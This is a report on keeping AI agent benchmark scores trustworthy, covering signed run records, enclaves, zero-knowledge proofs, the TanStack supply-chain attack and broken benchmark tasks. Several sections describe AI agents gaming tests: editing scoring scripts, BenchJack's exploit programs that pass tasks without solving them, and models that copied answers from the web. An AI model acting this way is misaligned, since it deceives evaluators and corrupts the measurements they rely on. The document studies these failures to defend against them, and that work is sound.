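The simplest way to inflate a score is to leave out tasks. An evaluator who drops ten tasks that the agent failed can turn 62 successes out of 100 into 62 out of 90, or 69%. An evaluator can also run the pack several times and report only the best result. If an agent has a 58% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, one run will usually score within about five points of 58%, but the best of five runs will average about 64%. Or the evaluator can make up a higher score.

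The agent can also spoil the result by changing the grader during the run. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents built on two small language models to improve three machine-learning programs. The agents could edit everything in their workspace, including the scoring script, and nobody told them to cheat. In half of the runs, they tried to change how the score was calculated. Scoring with a clean copy of the script from outside the workspace stopped these changes from affecting the result, though the median run took 25% to 31% longer.

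The tampering rate of one half is weak evidence of how often other agents would tamper. The rate was the same for both models, and each of the two agent designs made up half of the runs, so one design may account for all the tampering.

An agent working on Quillmere-100 could tamper with its grading without editing the grader. With administrator rights in a shared container, it could replace the `python` program that the grader calls, and every file in the pack would still match its digest. Running the grader in Harbor's optional separate sandbox would prevent this.

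Readers have less need for proof of the original run when they can repeat it themselves, as they can with a public task pack and an openly released model. Proof is most useful when the model is private, the tasks are secret, or a rerun would be too expensive.

### What a run record has to contain

| Item | Entry for the reported run | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pack | The digest *D* of version 1.1 and a list of the tasks attempted | The evaluator could drop tasks or use an older version |
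| Model | A digest of the model's weights (its learned numbers), or the exact version name of a hosted model | A stronger model's score could pass as a weaker model's |
| Settings | The harness, time limits and number of attempts per task | A score from five attempts per task could look like a score from one |
| Grader | A digest computed as grading began, and where the grader ran | The agent or the evaluator could have changed the grader |
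| Logs | The agent's commands, their output and each task's result | Nobody could trace the total back to the tasks |
| Score | 62 of 100, from the only run or from one of several | The evaluator could report any number, or only the best run |

As with the files in a pack, one signature has to cover all six items, or the evaluator could pair one model's name with another model's logs. The model is the hardest item to identify exactly. Anyone with an open model's weights can compute their digest, but a company that hosts a private model usually gives out only a name and can change the model behind it.

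It also matters who signs, because an evaluator could sign a false record.

### Hugging Face's "verified" badge

Hugging Face gathers benchmark results from its model pages into leaderboards. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which described the feature as a work in progress in March 2026, an entry needs only the dataset's name, the task's name and the score. The dataset revision is optional, so an entry of 0.62 on Quillmere-100 could refer to version 1.0 or 1.1. Notes about the settings are also optional.

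An entry can also carry a `verifyToken`. If the token is valid, the result gets a "verified" badge, which means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service, HF Jobs, using the Inspect framework.

A reader who relies on the badge trusts Hugging Face instead of the evaluator. The company runs the job, checks the token, hosts the dataset and displays the leaderboard. This is an improvement because Hugging Face usually has less reason than a model's developer to want a high score, but a mistake or break-in there could affect every verified result. The format also has no field for the number of runs, so an evaluator might run five jobs and submit the best. Hugging Face could easily fix the version problem by requiring the revision for verified results.

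### A proposal to require proof at conferences

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want every paper with experiments to include a signed record of the computation that produced its numbers. "Nonrepudiable" means that the author can't later alter or deny the record. They point out that conferences ask for checklists and sometimes code, but working code only shows that a program can produce results, and the paper's numbers may have come from a different run.

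They built a tool called K-Veritas to show that their proposal is practical:

1. The evaluator types `kveritas run` in front of the usual command.
2. The tool saves what the program prints, computes digests of the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory and graphics-chip (GPU) use every second.
3. It reduces the whole record to one digest and sends only that digest to an outside service.
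4. The service signs the digest with a key that the evaluator never holds. Anyone can then verify the report.

For AI agents, the tool records each action in a chain. If *eⱼ* is the record of action *j*, its link is *ℓⱼ = H(eⱼ ∥ ℓⱼ₋₁)*, where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ∥ joins two pieces of data. Because each link includes the one before it, deleting or moving an action changes every later link. The service signs the last link.

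Keita and Homan show that nobody can pass off an altered record as the original without forging a signature or finding two records with the same digest. But this guarantee only covers changes made after the tool writes the record. The tool runs on the evaluator's computer, and the service signs a digest without seeing the data it was computed from. Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the computer's operating system can give the tool false readings.

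They argue that faking a result would at least require real computation or a compromised operating system, whereas now it takes only a text editor. This is less convincing for benchmarks of hosted models, because the model runs on another company's computers. The evaluator's machine has little to do, so a short script that prints "62" might not look suspicious. K-Veritas has already signed a record of a run that lasted 1.8 seconds. The report included a statement that there were too few hardware readings to judge the run, so readers need to check the record as well as the signature.

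The tool handles repeated runs better because it registers every run with the service, including failed ones, and the report gives the total. However, an evaluator can still do trial runs without the tool.

Keita and Homan propose that conferences make the records voluntary at first, then expected, and finally required. They estimate this would take three to eight years. They want several independent signing services because they take seriously the objection that a single one would have too much power over science. Their public registry held 43 records in October 2026, so the approach has had little testing outside their own project.

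### Running the test in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software the enclave loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a private model with private tasks:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a digest of the image together with the public key.
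2. The model's developer and the auditor each verify this signature. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the tasks and grading code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the digests and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, tasks and grading code to the score. A transparency log stores the statement.

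The researchers' prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave.

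The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full model, which ran on the GPU with a larger context size. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use an audit of the compressed model to vouch for the full one, but the 7.5-point gap makes this hard to accept.

Newer hardware removes much of the overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and tested models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their signed statement for an evaluation covers the model, the test data, the score and the GPU's configuration. Producing such statements added less than 11% to the time for common operations. However, they measured this against a machine already running in protected mode, so the figure excludes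 any slowdown from the protection itself. Computing digests for records as the program read them from disk added much more time, lengthening one dataset analysis from 332 minutes to 577.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones on these newer GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of speed on the older H100.

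The signed statement shows that particular software ran a particular model on particular tasks and produced this score. To believe it, the reader has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves. They argue that encrypted memory keeps out attackers with physical access to the machine, but Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantee. For benchmarks, it is safer to assume that the enclave doesn't protect against physical attacks, since the company under test may own the machine.

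Both teams used tests made up of separate prompts, such as multiple-choice questions and translations. For Quillmere-100, the enclave would also have to protect the container and every command the agent runs in it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmark results. A developer publishes a digest of the model's weights, then proves for each test question that a model with this digest gives the stated answer. The reader never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer.

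These proofs take an enormous amount of computing. The largest language model in their tests had only 250,000 parameters, and each proof took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. Even for a model this small, proving 10,000 tokens would take 322 days if the proofs ran one after another, though several computers could share the work.

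Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into layers and proves each one separately.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes |
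| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 14 minutes (projected) |

The tests used different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable. Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2 Small's width and projected the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes its own method, which takes milliseconds, but it achieves this speed by replacing cryptographic assumptions with ones that rest on experiments.

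Developers can avoid most of the proving work by making proofs only on request. South and colleagues suggest that the developer publish all the answers immediately and prove the ones readers challenge. If 10 of 100 answers are false and a reader challenges 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about 90%.

These proofs depend on standard cryptography and on a correct translation of the model into mathematical form. They cover the model's answers but not the rest of an agent's run. South and colleagues note that proving the results of a coding test while keeping the model's code private would be much harder, because the proof would also have to cover running the code. Quillmere's tasks would pose the same problem, but the proof would have to cover running a whole Linux container instead of one program.

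### Canary strings and encrypted tasks

Publishing a pack helps outsiders find its mistakes, but its answers can end up in AI companies' training data. Keeping the pack secret avoids this, but outsiders can't inspect it.

A canary string is a partial remedy for public packs that is easy to add. Quillmere generates a long random string that appears nowhere else and puts it in every file of the pack. AI companies can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string from its first few characters. If the model does so, it almost certainly saw the string in training.

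Canary strings depend on cooperation and are easy to lose. Someone who copies a solution into a blog post may leave out the string, and a translation or summary of a task probably won't include it. A model may therefore have learned the answers even if it fails to complete the string, or it may complete the string after seeing only a web page that quoted it.

Encryption is a stronger barrier. Quillmere could encrypt its graders and solutions before publishing them, so that web scrapers collect only unreadable data. If the password is on the same page, this prevents accidental copying but not deliberate copying. If Quillmere gives the password only to approved evaluators, any of them can leak it. The benchmark software should also decrypt the graders only after the agent has stopped, or the agent may find the answers.

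Encrypting files doesn't hide the questions from whoever runs the model. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send it the instructions in readable form, and the company can keep them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this either. Wang notes that his method can hide the input from the people who check a proof, but not from the company that produces it.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concluded that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets poorly. Enclaves have since begun to improve this protection. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini model in which neither side could see the other's material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used unreleased prompts on Gemini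 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, while Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material.

The pilot shows that a large company will accept such a test for one of its commercial models. But the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep their prompts hidden from Google.

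### Committing to an answer without revealing it

If Quillmere keeps a task secret, evaluators may wonder whether it changed the answer after seeing the results. A hash lets Quillmere commit to the answer in advance without revealing it until later.

Suppose the answer to one secret task is $4,731.06. If Quillmere published the SHA-256 digest of `4731.06`, anyone could recover the answer. There are only a million amounts from $0.00 to $9,999.99, so a laptop can compute all their digests within seconds and find the amount whose digest matches.

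Quillmere can prevent this by adding a salt, a random value that makes the digest impossible to guess:

1. Quillmere generates a random salt *r*, 16 bytes long, for this answer only.
2. It computes *c = H(r ∥ a)*, where *a* is the answer `4731.06`, and publishes *c* before the test.
3. After the test, it publishes *r* and *a*.
4. Anyone can compute *H(r ∥ a)* and check that it equals *c*.

An outsider who wants to test a single guess now has to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts. At a trillion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. Quillmere can't swap in a different answer later either, because it would need to find another answer and salt that give the same digest.

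The salt's length has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise Quillmere could later claim that the "4" belonged to the salt and that the answer was 731.06. Each answer also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would make the other answers easy to guess.

An ordinary signed manifest can leak answers in the same way, since it lists a plain digest for every file. If a file contains only `4731.06`, a reader of the manifest can work out the answer without seeing the file. Adding a line of random characters to the file prevents this.

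South and colleagues suggest publishing the digest of a whole private benchmark so a company can show it tested two models on the same hidden tasks. But a dishonest publisher could prepare several sets of answers, commit to each separately and later reveal only the most convenient one. Evaluators should therefore insist on a single commitment that covers the whole pack.

A transparency log gives a commitment a reliable date, but a log entry can reveal more than the publisher intended. If Quillmere signs a private pack with Sigstore's keyless method, the public entry shows who signed and when. The signer's identity may include a repository name, and AI companies could learn what to train for from a name like `quillmere/tax-fraud-tests`. Frequent entries may show that Quillmere is still fixing the pack. Entries stay in the log, so Quillmere should choose a neutral repository name before signing.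 It could instead sign with a long-lived key without logging the signature, but then it would need another way to prove the date.

Someone still needs to inspect hidden tasks. Quillmere could let a second laboratory read them in confidence and sign a statement about what it found. It could also publish tasks and their salts once it stops using them, so anyone can check the answers against the commitments. By then, a faulty grader may have affected years of published scores.

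## Whether altered packs, compromised publishers or flawed tasks do most harm

Signing mainly protects evaluators from unknowingly using a pack that somebody changed after its publisher released it. Critics think two other dangers are larger. One is that the publisher may be hostile, or an attacker may take over an honest publisher's release process. In both cases the hostile files come with genuine signatures. The other is that an honest publisher may sign tasks that measure badly. All of these can happen, so the disagreement is about how often each one does and how much harm it does. An attack in May 2026 and a series of benchmark audits provide some evidence.

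### How an attacker published through TanStack's own workflow

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes, all with valid provenance attestations. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. His account and a later analysis by SLSA agree on the main steps:

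1. The attacker copied TanStack's public repository and proposed a change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built each proposed change to measure its effect on the size of the code. It ran the stranger's code with access to the main repository's cache, a store of downloaded files that later builds reuse.
2. That code put doctored files in the cache. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, so its page showed no changes.
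3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the doctored files.
4. The malware took the temporary token that identified the workflow to npm, and used it to upload the malicious packages.

The release workflow's tests failed in both runs involved, so it skipped its publishing step, but the malware could publish without that step. The attacker didn't need a maintainer's password or any change to the workflow's file.

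Anyone who installed one of these versions ran a program that collected cloud passwords, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the program tried to infect those too. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alert of its own, and Linsley admitted that the maintainers had been lucky, because the malware might have gone unnoticed for hours longer if it hadn't broken their tests.

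Benchmark projects are vulnerable to the same kind of attack because they invite strangers to contribute tasks and then run the submitted code to test it. Suppose Quillmere's repository automatically runs the reference solution in every proposed task. If that workflow shares a cache with `release.yml`, a malicious solution could alter all 100 graders in the next release, even if Quillmere rejects the task.

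TanStack has since removed the risky workflow trigger and turned off its build caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that GitHub closed this route into the cache on 26 June. Other routes remain. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* advises developers never to use the trigger TanStack removed, and traces an attack on another project, Rspack, to a different trigger with a similar weakness.

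### What the attestations proved

Several security companies reported that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Hartman (2026) repeated the claim and called the attack the first documented case of its kind on npm. SLSA disputes the level. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The platform that built TanStack's packages lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires, because one build could tamper with another's cache and reach the token used for signing.

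SLSA's correction is convincing because it relies on requirements stated explicitly in the specification. SLSA also argues that a true Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That is plausible, since the attacker got in through the cache, but the claim comes from the people who promote the standard. They concede that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain a conforming record.

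An evaluator who checked the provenance carefully would still have accepted the malware. The record correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so it would have matched the expected values.

The record was probably more useful to investigators. It pointed to TanStack's own pipeline, which made an impostor's package or a stolen npm password an unlikely explanation. TanStack traced the uploads to two runs of the release workflow, and about two hours after the last upload it had identified and cleared the poisoned cache. But neither account says how much the investigators relied on the attestations, and the first public report identified the attack from a strange dependency listed in the packages. SLSA points out that both runs had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

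Pinning would have protected users better than provenance did. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version by digest, and didn't upgrade that day, would not have received the malicious files. An independent rebuild from the public source would also have produced bytes that differed from the release. A threshold signature could have stopped the release if people outside the pipeline had held the keys. Linsley complained that once npm trusts a workflow, any code running in it can publish without human review.

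### AI packages hit in 2026

The malware spread from TanStack to roughly 170 packages on npm and PyPI. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists two of particular interest to AI developers: version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library for calling Mistral AI's models, and `guardrails-ai`, a library for checking language model output. NewMaxx also attributes an earlier attack on Lightning, a library for training models, to the same group. LiteLLM, a library for calling models, also had a backdoored release earlier in the year.

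Evaluation software often calls models through libraries like `mistralai` and LiteLLM. A team that compares models from several companies may keep a paid key for each company on one machine, making that machine an attractive target. The May attack might have done less damage than one would expect from the number of infected packages. According to Hartman, the security company Wiz found that the password-stealing code didn't work in the infected npm packages from Mistral and UiPath because the attacker had assembled it incorrectly.

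Neither Hartman nor NewMaxx names a benchmark publisher or task registry among the victims. This is weak evidence that there were none, because both name only some of the affected packages. A benchmark developer could also have installed an affected package and lost a publishing token without appearing on any list.

### Faulty tasks in authentic benchmarks

There is much more evidence of harm from flawed tasks. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, AI agents try to fix problems in real software projects, and their fixes are checked with the projects' own tests. FrontierMath is the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

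| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | The public set of 731 tasks | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | The problems that Epoch AI reviewed for its June 2026 update | 42% of all problems |

The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, so it comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. According to Useful Machines, a blog that summarizes the audit, the faults were in the tests or the problem descriptions, and included tests that reject working solutions. The true share for the full benchmark could be higher than 16%, because the other 362 tasks were not audited. It is unlikely to be as high as 59%, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely than average to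 be broken. People had reviewed all 500 tasks before release.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder reports that top scores had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI blamed the broken tasks on tests written to check one specific change.

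If the broken 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests may accept wrong solutions. The model may also have guessed what an overly strict test required, or learned the original fix from its training data. So nobody can correct the score by adding 30 points or treating 70% as the maximum.

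OpenAI has a stake in these findings, since its own models are scored on the tests it criticizes. But Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (31%), which makes a figure of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro more believable. Epoch's figure for FrontierMath is also credible, because an organization gains little by exaggerating errors in its own benchmark.

A signature on any of these benchmarks would still have verified.

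### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

OpenAI and Epoch audited individual tasks for faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses that let an agent pass without doing the work. It presents BenchJack, a tool that uses an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent studies how the benchmark computes scores, searches for eight kinds of weakness, and then writes a program that gets the highest score it can without solving any tasks. The program must use the benchmark's normal entry point and can only do what a tested model could do.

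BenchJack attacked ten popular benchmarks, with 8,614 tasks between them, and got near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes very different kinds of task. On SWE-bench Verified, the attack needed only a nine-line file that changes every result to a pass. The grader restores the original test files before running them, but it leaves any new files the agent has created, and the testing program loads this one automatically.

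BenchJack also reported 219 flaws. That count is weaker evidence than the working attacks, because some of the flaws would do no harm on their own and an AI system did the counting. The count also matters less than how few weaknesses an attacker needs. Most of the successful attacks relied on a design choice that affected nearly every task, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. This was the main weakness in Terminal-Bench, and Harbor's optional separate sandbox for the grader is meant to address it.

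Repaired benchmarks were often still open to new attacks. After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original attacks almost never worked. But BenchJack found new ways to attack the patched versions, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and by the end BenchJack found no vulnerable tasks in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack and the patching agent were both built on Claude Code, so they may have missed some of the same flaws.

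BenchJack shows how an agent could cheat, using a program that searched for ways to do so. Agents in ordinary tests may solve the tasks honestly even if the grader is easy to fool.

### Agents that looked up the answer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evidence of cheating in ordinary tests. It built an AI tool to search its past evaluation logs, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reports.

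One form of cheating was looking up later code. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects whose developers have already fixed them, so newer versions of the software contain the answers. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install packages. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used this access to read the newer code and then passed. CAISI didn't find any other model doing this successfully. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed the tests on five tasks with code that clearly didn't fix the problem.

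These cases would change a score by about one percentage point at most, much less than the faulty tests might change it. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Its tool may have missed some cases.

Some tests give agents more opportunity to cheat. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, and competitors or organizers have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge, and one in which o3 did. Separately, CAISI accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a known security flaw in a server, GPT-4o passed one task by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding.

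Other evaluators have seen larger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI found that models' performance on certain benchmarks fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the answers were stored. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history, and without those answers it would have scored about 61%.

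CAISI's counts, published in late 2025, cover models that are now old. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported on newer tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which every model tested from Anthropic and OpenAI cheated to some extent.

Looking up answers doesn't alter the pack, and the publisher isn't always at fault when agents do it. Agents could look up answers on SWE-bench Verified because CAISI chose to allow internet access. A stricter network rule would have prevented this, but signing the pack would not have.

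### The case for treating every pack as untrusted code

If hostile code can have a valid signature and authentic tasks can be badly broken, an evaluator might reasonably ignore the publisher's identity and focus on the pack. The evaluator would review its files, run them on an isolated machine with no valuable passwords, and block any network access the tasks don't need.

This approach works whether the publisher is honest, hostile or compromised. It also works for the many unsigned packs, and evaluators can adopt it today because it doesn't depend on a registry or a standards body.

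Network limits are especially useful because they protect both the machine and the score. If a container can reach only the model provider's address, malware can't send stolen keys to the attacker's server, and an agent can't read later code on GitHub. The TanStack malware sent its data through an encrypted messaging network, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, says that blocking that network's addresses was the only way to stop this at the network level. An evaluator who allows only a few known good addresses doesn't have to learn the bad ones first, as a defender who blocks them does.

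Careful review can find problems that no signature would reveal. Wang and colleagues offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can reach the grader. CAISI recommends reading transcripts when a team adds a benchmark and when it tests a new model, since a new model may find a loophole that earlier ones missed. Claude's security check of entries in the Inspect Evals Register shows that an AI system can do part of this review.

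However, each of these measures has a drawback. Tasks that download packages during a run will fail without a network, so someone has to build complete container images in advance. In Harbor, the pack's author writes the default network rule, so a cautious evaluator has to impose their own. The agent also needs to call its model, and if the paid key is inside the container, hostile code can still misuse it. It is safer to keep the key outside the container, in a separate program that forwards only requests to the model.

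Review is even harder to rely on. TanStack's malicious file was about 2.3 megabytes of deliberately unreadable code, and it wasn't in the project's main repository. Someone who carefully read the repository and then installed the package would have missed it. A reviewer therefore has to examine the exact files that will run and record their digest so that other people know what the review covered. That record is a basic form of provenance, so relying on review doesn't let an evaluator ignore provenance.

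Isolation also does nothing for a faulty grader.

### Defect notices, recalls and corrected scores

Supporters of signing can accept all this and still argue that flawed tasks make signed versions more useful. Benchmarks will keep having defects, so publishers need a way to tell evaluators exactly which copies are affected.

The response to the TanStack attack shows how this works for software. The OSV advisory lists each affected package with the version that introduced the malware and the version that fixed it, so a program can compare the list with what is installed on a computer. Users needed the list because TanStack couldn't delete most of the malicious versions, as npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)* shows a later entry for the same attack with a deadline of 10 June for action.

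OSV's list of affected versions is incomplete for the package `@tanstack/history`. It includes only 1.161.9, but Linsley's timeline shows that the attacker also published 1.161.12. OSV also gives a range, from 1.161.9 up to the fixed version, 1.161.13, so software that reads the range will catch both bad versions, but software that reads only the list of individual versions will miss 1.161.12. A notice that gave the digest of every bad file would be harder to misread.

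For a benchmark, a notice could also let evaluators correct old scores. Suppose Quillmere announces that ten tasks in version 1.1 have faulty graders, and lists their digests. The evaluator who reported 62 out of 100 finds that the agent had passed four of the ten. Without those ten tasks, the score is 58 out of 90, or 64%. The evaluator doesn't have to rerun anything, as long as they kept the result for each task.

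Most of this benefit comes from digests, which an unsigned manifest would also provide. The signature helps evaluators confirm that Quillmere issued the notice. Without it, an AI company could issue a notice in Quillmere's name declaring that the tasks its model failed were faulty.

Publishers shouldn't be the only ones who can issue notices, though. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo, a benchmark that other people had created to test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. CAISI could issue a signed notice to tell other users about the bugs, and they could decide whether to accept its judgment. CAISI also uses a private version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with its own. When CVE-Bench's developers released an update to close several loopholes, CAISI had to add the changes to its version. Digests for individual tasks would show which of its copies still matched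 the faulty originals.

### What an incident count would have to measure

On present evidence, flawed tasks do the most harm to scores. Auditors have found faults in a sixth to two-fifths of the tasks in several leading benchmarks, and these faults affect everyone who uses those benchmarks. Compromised publishers do the most harm to developers' computers, because a single attack like the one on TanStack can expose every password on a machine.

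Alteration after release is the least documented of the three problems. None of the audits described here, and none of the accounts of the TanStack attack, describes a shared benchmark that somebody altered between the publisher and the evaluator. But these investigators weren't looking for such a case, and an evaluator who never compares digests wouldn't notice one. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about how often alteration happens.

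For a fair comparison, researchers would have to search equally hard for altered packs, compromised publishers and flawed tasks. To measure alteration, they could choose 1,000 published benchmark results at random, obtain the digests of the packs that the evaluators ran, and compare them with the publishers' originals. If they found no malicious changes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. Alteration would then be a minor problem for scores compared with flawed tasks. If they found malicious changes in even 5% of results, signing would be much more urgent. They should count accidental changes separately, such as a colleague's edit to a cached grader, because a digest can catch those without a signature.

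For compromised publishers, the researchers would need the number of malicious releases in a year and the number of evaluators who ran them. For flawed tasks, they would need audits of randomly chosen tasks, since OpenAI's sample of 138 can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. They should also record the damage in each case, measuring wrong scores by the size of the error in percentage points and the number of results affected, and stolen keys by the money lost and systems exposed. These records could show which danger does most harm to scores and which does most harm to machines, but not which is worst overall, because there is no obvious way to compare the two kinds of harm.

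Researchers can't carry out the first part of this study for most past results unless the evaluators kept the packs they ran or recorded their digests.

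## Whether publishers will sign and evaluators will check

A signature protects an evaluator only if the publisher makes one and somebody checks it. Advocates think new tools have nearly solved the problem of getting publishers to sign. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes how the security company helped PyPI introduce attestations. About 20,000 packages could produce them without their developers changing anything. According to Sigstore, those developers don't have to manage keys either.

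Sceptics point out that few publishers used older signing systems properly and few users checked the signatures. They expect unchecked signatures to add work for publishers and give users false confidence. Trail of Bits concedes in its post that attestations protect users only if somebody verifies them, and that Python's installers didn't yet verify them.

### Signing before keyless tools

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing from 2015 to 2023 among packages with at least five versions. Their results for 2023 were:

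| Registry | Rule on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Optional until May, then discontinued | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The Hugging Face row counts commits instead of finished models. Of about 2.02 million commits, 1,240 had signatures and 296 of those were valid.

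Maven Central's rule got publishers to sign, but it didn't ensure that their signatures were valid. Nearly all of the bad signatures involved a problem with the public key, which had often expired. Of the Maven files whose keys eventually expired, publishers had signed 16.8% after the expiration date, so those signatures were never valid. If many users had been checking, somebody would probably have complained. Docker's tool avoided the problem by blocking uploads of bad signatures.

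Schorlemmer and colleagues found no clear rise in signing after publicity about the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest on a software supplier. Registry decisions had more effect. Signing on PyPI, for example, fell after the registry removed signatures from its web pages in 2018. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was roughly 40 times as likely as an average package to have a later release signed. The researchers conclude that getting started is the hard part, but the same pattern would appear if some developers simply care more about signing than others.

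In May 2023, PyPI stopped supporting PGP, an older signing system in which publishers manage their own long-lived keys. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) reported that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures in three years. About 30% of the keys weren't on the major public servers where users would look for them. Only 36% were unexpired and tied to an identity, as a meaningful check requires. Even if those keys had made every signature, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded. PyPI's maintainers still had to account for signatures whenever they changed how the registry stored files.

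These figures somewhat understate the demand for signing, because PyPI had spent years discouraging it and some projects published their signatures elsewhere. One participant in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, explained that OpenStack's projects did this and that Linux distributors knew where to find them. The PGP experience is strong evidence against optional signing with self-managed keys, but much weaker evidence against signatures that a release workflow makes automatically.

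### Uptake since 2024

PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, compared with the 0.2% of files that had PGP signatures in 2023. Attestations require trusted publishing, in which a project's registered workflow uploads releases without a stored password. A little over 20% of uploads were made this way, so most of the uploads that could have had an attestation did. Attesting by default seems to work, and the main limit is how many projects use trusted publishing.

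PyPI also learned from the bad PGP signatures. According to PyPI (2024), the registry verifies each attestation during upload and rejects any that fail.

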